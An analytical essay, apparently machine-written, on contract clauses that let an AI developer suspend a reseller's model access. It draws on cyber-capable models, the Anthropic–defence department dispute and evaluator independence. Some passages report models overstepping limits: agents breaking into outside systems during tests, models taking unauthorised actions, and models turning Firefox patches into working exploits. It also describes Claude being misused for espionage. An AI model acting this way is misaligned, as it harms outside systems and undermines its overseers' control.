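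If harm fell in proportion, closing 36% of the flaws would prevent a further $3.4 billion in harm during the seven months after the substitute appears, and more in later years. The actual reduction might be smaller, because an attacker may need only one open flaw. It might be larger, because serious attacks often depend on several flaws in a row, so repairing one can stop the whole attack.

A full suspension would waste much of the five months, because defenders would lose the model too. Limiting access to vetted users would avoid this.

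### Did the delay help defenders?

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for a similar reason. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, not just to find them.

The earliest partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that a short delay lets defenders find flaws, but it isn't good evidence that many computers became safer. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* argues that finding flaws was never going to be the hard part.

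Some companies can repair their products quickly. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, scanned more than 130 products in a month and found 75 real flaws, over seven times its usual number, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. The company had already repaired them all. Its technology chief thought organisations had three to five months before attackers caught up, which is close to the measured lag.

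A security company with its own engineers is not typical, though. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that most attacks use flaws for which a patch exists but the victim hasn't installed it. Technical staff often have to test a patch first, and installing it can mean shutting down a system. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* made the same point, saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

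Publishing a repair also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security repairs for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them. Epoch later found that GLM-5.3 could do something similar with Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. This worked against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch spent about $100,000 on Chrome without similar success. Epoch warned Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which closed the flaw that the attacks relied on.

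The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for software that updates itself within days and for companies that can repair their own systems, and much weaker for hospitals and factories with old equipment. If most of P's customers are like these hospitals and factories, five months may not be enough.

### Why terms of use rarely stop misusers

D's estimate also depends on whether D can keep misusers out. Nearly every developer bans cyberattacks in its terms of use, but a ban does little to stop someone already willing to commit a crime.

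In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. A licence usually works because a copyright owner permits use on certain conditions. But copyright protects human expression, and a model's weights are numbers that a computer produced during training. If nobody owns a copyright in them, the developer may have nothing to license. The same problem affects the model's answers. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves anyone free to copy.

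A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If one of P's customers published a list of flaws that D's model had found, D would have no contract with the strangers who used the list. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms, though some had suspended accounts. Developers had clear cases to bring. For instance, the terms of openly available image models almost universally banned sexual images of real people made without consent, but many users made them. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued the owners of websites that offered such images.

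These doubts apply less to the agreement between D and P, because both companies signed it and D doesn't need a copyright to stop answering requests on its own servers. Henderson and Lemley recommend that developers rely more on technical measures and that legislators ban harmful uses directly.

A developer can have the legal right to restrict a model's use without the technical means to do so. This is clearest with "responsible AI" licences, which allow people to download a model but forbid listed uses. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but the licensor has no connection to copies running on other people's computers. It could distribute the model with software that checks for permission, but anyone who has the weights can usually write other software to run them. Some developers don't reserve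 even the legal right. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released that model's weights under the MIT licence, which permits any use.

California has tried to make developers act through its AI Transparency Act, which requires them to ensure that AI-generated content carries a hidden label. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and the state can enforce this duty without relying on copyright. A licensee that has the weights can still ignore this duty until somebody notices.

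### Who pays for the harm

Developers' terms also affect how much they lose if a customer misuses a model. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their systems "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. Most also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic went furthest in requiring business customers to cover essentially any claim arising from their access, even if they had followed its terms.

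The 2026 terms discussed earlier are not much more generous. Anthropic still caps the damages it pays, and customers must cover some third parties' claims under OpenAI's addendum for trusted cyber access.

A limit of this kind binds only the companies that signed the contract, so a hospital that suffers an attack can still try to sue D. But if P had promised to cover such claims, D would bear less of the damage and have less reason to suspend. If that promise reduced D's share from the 5% assumed earlier to 2%, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 25%, rather than 10%, for D to save money by suspending. P should therefore refuse to cover claims that arise because D kept supplying a model it knew to be dangerous.

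### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to help spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had posed as a security company carrying out authorised tests, and they broke into a few of their targets.

Anthropic's terms already banned using its service for break-ins like these, so a stricter ban would have changed nothing. Anthropic noticed the activity that September and, over about ten days, investigated it, closed the accounts it found and warned the organisations affected. These steps stopped the campaign on its service. They came too late to prevent the first break-ins, but they gave victims a chance to remove the intruders.

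The four steps help to show how useful it was to close the accounts. Only the attackers lost access, so harmless customers were unaffected. The harm was serious. The attackers could have opened new accounts or moved to a rival developer's model, perhaps within days, but the rival might have detected them too. An open-weight model would have been a weaker substitute in 2025, because AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months that year.

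In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects more campaigns of this sort because attackers can now run good open-weight models privately and without safeguards. No company would see their requests or have an account to close.

A contract that required identity checks might have slowed GTG-1002, although a state can set up a company convincing enough to pass them. An access clause triggered by danger would have helped only if Anthropic had already limited the tool to vetted users, and that limit would have cut off many ordinary programmers to stop one group. If the attackers had come through a reseller such as P, the customer code in paragraph 21 of the invented agreement would have let D block only them.

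### Break-ins during tests

In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and in other incidents involving the contractor Irregular, models broke into outside systems while their developers or contractors were testing them. No customer misused a model in any of these incidents.

An access clause does not prevent this, because the developer keeps its own access however dangerous the model is. OpenAI could still have run the evaluation even if it had withheld the models involved from every customer. Suspending a model may even add to the risk, since the developer then has to test it more, often without safeguards.

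Different contracts could have helped, most obviously the one between the developer and its contractor in Irregular's case. That contract could have made access to the model conditional on proof that the test environment was closed off from outside systems. It could also have required a written list of permitted targets and a person with the authority and means to stop the test.

OpenAI had no such contract for its own evaluation. It could have promised a partner or an insurer that it would isolate its tests, but the promise would have mattered only if the partner or insurer inspected them. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by contract, because it had no reason to expect the attack. A legal duty to isolate such tests would protect outsiders better, because they would not need a contract.

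Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack, according to The Next Web. The same open-weight model that shortens the delay for attackers also helped a victim, so anyone estimating D should not assume that the arrival of a substitute is purely bad.

### Limits and tests in the invented agreement

D and P could add these paragraphs to their invented agreement.

> (23) Within 30 days of a Trigger, D must send the Evaluator a written estimate of who loses access, what harm they could do with the Model, what substitutes they have, and when a better substitute is likely to appear. D must update the estimate every 60 days. (24) At either company's request, the Evaluator must run the Schedule 2 tests on a freely available model. If that model performs as well as the Model, the Evaluator must lift or relax the measure, unless P's service would still add substantially to the risk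 of Severe Harm. (25) During a measure, D must offer the Model to vetted organisations that repair widely used software, unless the Evaluator finds this unsafe. (26) Nobody may test the Model without its safeguards until a person outside the test team confirms that the Model cannot reach outsiders' systems. The Evaluator may stop any test. D must put these rules in its contracts with testing contractors, and must warn any victim within 24 hours of learning of a break-in.

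Paragraph 24 spares P a suspension that no longer prevents any misuse. The exception matters because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so running a private copy takes expensive hardware and some skill. P's service might still be far easier for an amateur to misuse, even if P's model and GLM-5.3 passed the same tests.

Paragraph 25 goes further than the duty to choose the mildest effective measure, because it lets defenders keep their access even when D has suspended everyone else. P may object if D sells this access directly, so P's lawyers could ask for a share of the fees.

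Paragraph 26 also binds the Evaluator, which has access under paragraph 6 to the Model without safeguards and could cause the kind of break-in it is supposed to help prevent.

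## Agreeing terms with a government that rejects the developer's judgement

Suppose cloud company P wants to resell developer D's models to its country's defence department under their hypothetical agreement. At worst, P can sue D or stop paying it. A government can do both, and it can also regulate D, exclude it from public contracts or compel it to supply its models.

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened Anthropic with both exclusion and compulsion in a single meeting. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million over two years, and feared that the department's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Even $2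 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from that agreement in a year. When D considered a suspension earlier, it counted only P's lost fees, but with a government customer it would also have to count the business it could lose elsewhere.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

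Anthropic relied heavily on its judgement of Claude's reliability, particularly for weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not currently conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

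Anthropic's objection to surveillance was only partly about reliability. It thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. Anthropic added that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The restriction on weapons could therefore end when the models improve, but the one on surveillance probably could not.

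Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude, and it had no technical means to access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, claimed that Anthropic wanted more than this. He declared that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an exception that depends on a phone call can seem worse to a commander than a fixed ban. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

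### The deadline and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

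Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the defence department. Hegseth then announced the designation and banned every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute supported this ban. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

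Anthropic sued in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the two orders and the designation under a military procurement law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
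| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Found the orders and the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one |

In March the Californian judge, Rita Lin, wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Fortune (2026) reported. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The military procurement law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She took this to mean covert acts and hacks, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is doing neither.

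The appeals court applied a law with broader wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so the majority did not require hostile intent. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

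The majority also accepted the department's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the supporting evidence: Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. This evidence seems thin. In the Californian case, the refusals involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Neither side in that case disputed that Amodei had told the department, before the ban, that he had no objection to the operation one of his executives had questioned. But the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

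The different laws explain most of the difference between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin thought it was because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court thought it was because Anthropic refused a contract term. The second view is worse for developers that want an access clause because, if it is right, they could face exclusion over the terms they want even if they say nothing in public.

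On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

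At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 Act was still in force, and the department could exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. A permanent injunction blocked the wider measures.

Other parts of the government were still buying from Anthropic. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had become available on Amazon's cloud for American government work. Only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements can use it. These agencies evidently accept a restricted release when the model is useful enough and the developer's conditions are about who may use it.

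### A ban on uses and a finding of danger

Anthropic's limits ruled out two uses from the beginning. They were not an access clause, because no test result or determination could have ended the department's access to Claude. D's clause would let D suspend a whole model partway through the contract, and D could do this in practice because it runs the model on its own servers.

The department would have more reason to fear D's clause than Anthropic's limits. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the 2018 Act, after the ruling, covers a supplier's potential to deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. Paragraph 16 of the invented agreement gives D that potential, because it lets D switch the model off for 24 hours without notice.

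In another respect, D's clause would be easier to defend. The department can repeat the tests behind a finding that a model makes dangerous errors, but no test can settle whether a lawful form of surveillance is acceptable. The government also accepts that danger can justify withdrawing a model, as its June order on Claude Fable 5 showed, but it objects to a supplier making that decision for it.

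### OpenAI's contract with the department

OpenAI has also written limits into its defence contracts. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that these contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits closely resemble those Anthropic refused to drop.

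It is unclear why the department accepted OpenAI's limits when Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" term in every contract. He may have made an exception. Or the contracts may define the limits by existing law, so that they rule out only what was already illegal. In that case the limits would loosen whenever the law did, and they would not address Anthropic's objection that the law has fallen behind. The wording could also matter, because a model that recommends targets to a human officer arguably does not "direct" a weapon.

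OpenAI may also rely on technical safeguards. It and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff that the Californian court described. His opinion is weak evidence, because he runs a rival company and had just lost the department's business. The layer would let OpenAI block prohibited requests itself, which Anthropic never could do, but only if OpenAI controls the filters. If the department can turn them off, OpenAI has only its contract to rely on.

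If OpenAI and the department disagree about whether a use is prohibited, it is unclear who decides. OpenAI's statement describes the role of companies as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". This could mean that the two decide together, or that OpenAI advises and the department decides. D should settle this in its own contract, because otherwise the parties would probably discover the disagreement during an operation.

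### Civilian agencies

Hegseth's memorandum applies only to the defence department. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed its own terms for AI contracts. If these also require "any lawful use", a supplier could not keep a right to withhold a model from a lawful use it considers unsafe.

Civilian agencies can put pressure on a supplier even without such a rule. The 2018 Act lets executive agencies, including civilian ones, exclude suppliers, and since September's ruling they do not have to show that the supplier had bad intent. A health agency could so argue that D's right to suspend a model is itself a supply-chain risk. A court might defer to the agency less than the courts did to the military, since the appeals judges stressed in April that the country was in an active conflict.

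### A model withdrawn during an operation

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a government, and legislators and courts limit what it may do. Nobody elected D's managers, who see none of the secret intelligence behind a military decision. If the suppliers of software, fuel and trucks could each impose conditions beyond those in the law, a commander could not plan an operation without asking all of them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects if it takes the business and reserves that control.

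The developer argues that a model may perform a lawful task badly. Autonomous weapons may be legal even if the model cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. The developer trained the model and knows more than anyone else about how it fails. An engineer may likewise refuse to certify a bridge for lorries that are too heavy for it, even if the lorries are legal. The people a mistake would kill often have no say in the contract. And a government that can punish suppliers for reporting faults will hear about fewer of them.

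Suppose a defence department uses the developer's model to plan routes for 200 supply convoys through a heavily mined region. In tests before the operation, the model sent 1% of convoys onto a mined road. On the third day, the developer discovers that the rate is 3% in heavy rain, and rain has begun. If the developer withdraws the model, officers will have to plan the routes by hand.

| How the department plans the routes | Error rate | Convoys sent onto a mined road |
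|---|---|---|
| With the model | 3% | 6 |
| By hand, if few trained planners are left | 5% | 10 |
| By hand, if the planners are good | 2% | 4 |

D knows the first error rate, but only the department knows how good its planners are. If D withdraws the model on its own judgement, the withdrawal may send four more convoys onto mined roads. The government therefore has a very strong argument against sudden withdrawal. The same argument is much weaker support for demanding that D allow every lawful use, because the department also needs D to report the 3% promptly and honestly.

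The developer's argument justifies an immediate warning, and it would have justified refusing to approve the model for route planning, but it doesn't justify switching the model off on the third day. The argument is stronger if mistakes harm outsiders, for instance if the model picks targets and sometimes picks a hospital. Like D in the earlier illustration, the department would then bear only part of the damage and might accept too high an error rate.

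Anthropic's position was closer to this division than the government's public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### Government terms in the invented agreement

D, P and the defence department ("the Department") could add a schedule to the invented agreement that applies only to the Department.

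> (27) The Department may use the Model for any lawful purpose for which the Model has passed a Schedule 4 test. Each test sets a task, realistic conditions and a maximum rate of errors and wrongful refusals. The Department runs the tests and D may observe them. (28) The Department runs an encrypted copy of the Model on its own servers. D may not change the copy without the Department's written consent, and must supply decryption keys 210 days in advance. Paragraphs 16 and 17 do not apply to this copy. (29) If D has evidence that the copy no longer meets a Schedule 4 test, it must warn the Department at once. The Department decides whether to keep using the copy in a current operation, records its reasons, and pays for any harm that results from continuing. (30) Three experts with security clearance must decide within 14 days of a warning whether the copy still meets the test. D and the Department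 each choose one, and Schedule 4 names the third. If the copy fails, the Department must stop using it for that task, except in a current operation, and D may stop supplying new keys. (31) The Department may not treat a warning, or a public account of it by D that contains no secret information, as a reason to exclude D from other contracts.

Paragraph 27 builds on existing practice, because the Department and its cloud suppliers already test each Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. It covers wrongful refusals because refusals were part of the evidence against Anthropic. The Department can still use the model for any lawful purpose, but only after showing that the model can do the job.

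A test can settle an objection based on reliability, but not one based on values. D might not want to supply a surveillance system even if it passed every test of accuracy. D would then need the contract to exclude that use outright, which the American department's memorandum would allow only if the use was already illegal. If the Department won't agree to the exclusion, D should decline the contract before any operation depends on the model.

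Under the key arrangement in paragraph 28, D cannot cut the Department off suddenly. If D stops issuing keys, the Department's copy stops working after a transition period of 210 days. That length comes from the American case. On 5 March 2026 the US defense department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By 11 September it was still only "poised" to move its classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about 210 days after the order. Encryption does not rule out theft of the weights, so D should offer these terms only to a customer whose security it has checked.

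Paragraph 28 also exempts the Department from suspensions aimed at P's other customers. If D suspends the flaw-finding model because criminals might misuse it, D has little reason to cut off a vetted government team that uses the model for defence.

Under paragraph 29 the Department decides during an operation, because only it can compare the model with the alternative. It also pays for the consequences, which gives it a reason to take the warning seriously. The experts in paragraph 30 need security clearance because the realistic conditions of a military task are often secret. Few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, and most of them have worked for the government or a developer, so choosing the third expert may take longer than drafting the rest of the schedule.

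Paragraph 31 is the hardest to enforce. One department cannot promise how a president or another agency will act, and American courts do not read a contract as giving up the government's legal powers unless it does so unmistakably. The promise could still help D in court, because a department that had agreed in writing to receive warnings would find it harder to argue that a warning was a sign of sabotage.

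## Checking whether the clause will hold when using it is costly

Developer D and cloud company P have drafted 31 paragraphs of their invented agreement, and most of them cost little until one of D's models turns out to be dangerous. A suspension could then cost D hundreds of millions of dollars a month, and both companies might regret signing. Whether the clause holds depends on whether the two companies can delete it, whether P can pressure the decision-maker, whether outsiders can read it, whether competitors gain when D is cautious, and whether rivals can agree on terms.

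### Deleting the clause by agreement

Two companies can change their contract whenever both want to. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo stated the rule in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration* (1919): "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Microsoft and OpenAI appear to have dropped their AGI clause this way in April 2026. A term that forbids amendments gives little protection, because the companies can agree to delete it too.

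Suppose D and P delete their access clause in the third year, and a criminal then uses the flaw-finding model to shut down a hospital. The hospital could sue D for negligence, but it could hardly sue for breach of a deleted term. Even if the clause were still in force, the hospital would probably have no contract claim. Courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that outsider a right, and merely benefiting from the contract is not enough.

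New York's highest court applied this rule to a safety service in *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company had a contract with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A fire spread to a warehouse, and the owner claimed that the company knew about the fire but did not supply enough water. The owner lost because, although the city had bought the water for its residents' benefit, the company had not agreed to pay every resident whose property burned down. D and P chose New York law, so a court would probably treat the hospital like the warehouse owner.

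California courts take a similar approach. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies took government money to train and employ residents of a poor part of Los Angeles. The residents sued when the companies didn't provide the jobs, and the state's Supreme Court held that only the government could enforce the promise. Under the same court's 2019 ruling in *Goonewardene v. ADP*, outsiders must show that helping people like them was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting them sue fits what the parties wanted. A cloud company is unlikely to want every possible victim of a cyberattack to be able to sue.

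The parties can still give an outsider rights. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. Once the outsider has accepted the term or relied on it, the parties generally need the outsider's consent to remove the right. But commercial contracts often exclude the Act in a single sentence. D and P are unlikely to give such rights to the public, but they could give them to one organisation that acts for the public.

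### Pressure from the partner

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The same board had the authority to declare AGI, so the aftermath shows how well it could withstand a partner that disliked one of its decisions.

The board did not consult Microsoft. Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff, match their pay and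 replace the shares they would lose by leaving. Altman had returned to OpenAI by Tuesday night, with a new board.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's old board and, as one of its executives testified, "zero voting rights". Some have claimed that the 2019 contract let Microsoft terminate if OpenAI replaced its chief executive, but this remains unconfirmed. GeekWire's account of the court filings describes Microsoft's veto over major decisions in 2019 but no right to terminate. Microsoft didn't need that right, because once it had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, the directors risked being left in charge of a company with few employees.

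Microsoft's motive may have been mainly defensive. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. At the trial in May 2026 he testified that he had wanted to make sure Altman and Brockman "don't create a competing company", according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026). OpenAI's employees also put pressure on the board. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of them had expressed loyalty to Altman and Brockman and said they would resign. This dispute was about trust in Altman, and a board with strong evidence that a model was dangerous might have kept more of the staff on its side. But a finding of AGI would have threatened Microsoft's access to future models, giving it at least as much reason to intervene.

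P could try the same tactic on a smaller scale by hiring the Evaluator's team. The Evaluator makes the final determination in the invented agreement, and an evaluation team can be as small as METR's six people at Anthropic. Hiring that many people would cost P very little compared with the $4 billion a year it pays D. A general ban on hiring would be a poor solution, because Californian law voids most restrictions on changing jobs, and an agreement between companies not to hire each other's staff can break competition law. Banning only offers meant to influence a determination would be safer.

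### Secret terms

The exact wording of the 2019 clause on AGI became public in 2026, and only because of a lawsuit. Until then, legislators could not tell how much protection the clause offered. The terms from 2023 are still not public. Outsiders also can't complain that a developer has ignored a term they don't know exists.

An outside evaluator may not solve this problem, because its contract may be secret and may limit what it can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October 2026, weeks after both had endorsed editorial independence. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided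 what to publish. It reserved a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Developers have reason to worry that an evaluator could carry one company's methods to a rival. But the information that shows how dangerous a model is may also be a trade secret. If D could block publication, the Evaluator might find that D had kept supplying a dangerous model but be unable to explain the finding in public.

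A stock-market listing might help, because American rules require a listed company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends. The company may black out details that are both immaterial and commercially sensitive. If D were listed, it would probably have to file a $20 billion agreement with P. Microsoft was listed when it first invested in OpenAI in 2019, but the $1 billion investment was small for a company of its size, which may be why it did not disclose the contract in its filings.

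### The cost of being the only cautious company

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, the company reasoned that the world might become less safe if it paused while "less careful actors plowed ahead".

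This argument is serious. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, companies with weaker safeguards would soon have the most capable models, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry handles those models. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably do, so none of them will pause if they all act on it.

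FoxxeLabs also links the change to Anthropic's negotiations with the defence department. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, but that is weak evidence of a connection, because a comprehensive rewrite takes time to prepare and the stated reason was about other developers.

Other companies also relaxed their promises. A July report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest developers had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful (described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

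The companies' conduct that summer was more encouraging. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back some of its training in August, while Anthropic maintained that no pause was needed if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI accepted a delay at a particularly bad time. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the start of September.

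Competition therefore doesn't always prevent restraint. But these pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and none involved withdrawing a model that customers were already paying for. An access clause requires more, because D would have to switch off a product in use.

In the earlier illustration, D bore 5% of the damage from a $200 billion attack, or $10 billion. A suspension cost D only P's fees of $1 billion, so it saved D money if the chance of an attack exceeded 10%. Suppose other customers pay D $6 billion a year for the same model. Paragraph 11 requires D to suspend them too, which costs another $1.5 billion over three months. If a fifth of them then move to a rival for two years, D loses a further $2.4 billion.

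| Who suspends the model | D's cost | Chance of an attack above which D saves money |
|---|---|---|
| D, counting P's fees only | $1 billion | 10% |
| D alone, and a fifth of its other customers leave | $4.9 billion | 49% |
| D and its rivals, and no customers leave | $2.5 billion | 25% |

If the rule also applied to D's rivals, suspension would become worthwhile for D at roughly half the chance of an attack. The long contract with P has a similar but smaller effect, since P can't leave until a suspension has lasted 180 days.

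### Agreements between rivals

If every developer fears being the only cautious one, the obvious solution is an agreement among them. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that they could cooperate in a limited way when they tested each other's models and published the results (ETCentric, *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, 2025). Reasoning models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 resisted attempts to get past their safeguards, while GPT-4.1 was more susceptible.

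Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to agree on a binding contract for testing each other's models. The Information first reported this on 21 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The contract would have let each company test the other's models through the ordinary commercial interface, and both would have agreed not to keep the other's data. It excluded unreleased models, according to the summary in AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

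Accounts of what happened next conflict. AzerNEWS relays a report that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean account of the same report, adds that both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, said the companies were still negotiating. The claim that the deal collapsed comes from Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, who relied on another outlet's summary saying the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". It is safest to conclude only that lawyers worked on an agreement and that neither company has announced one.

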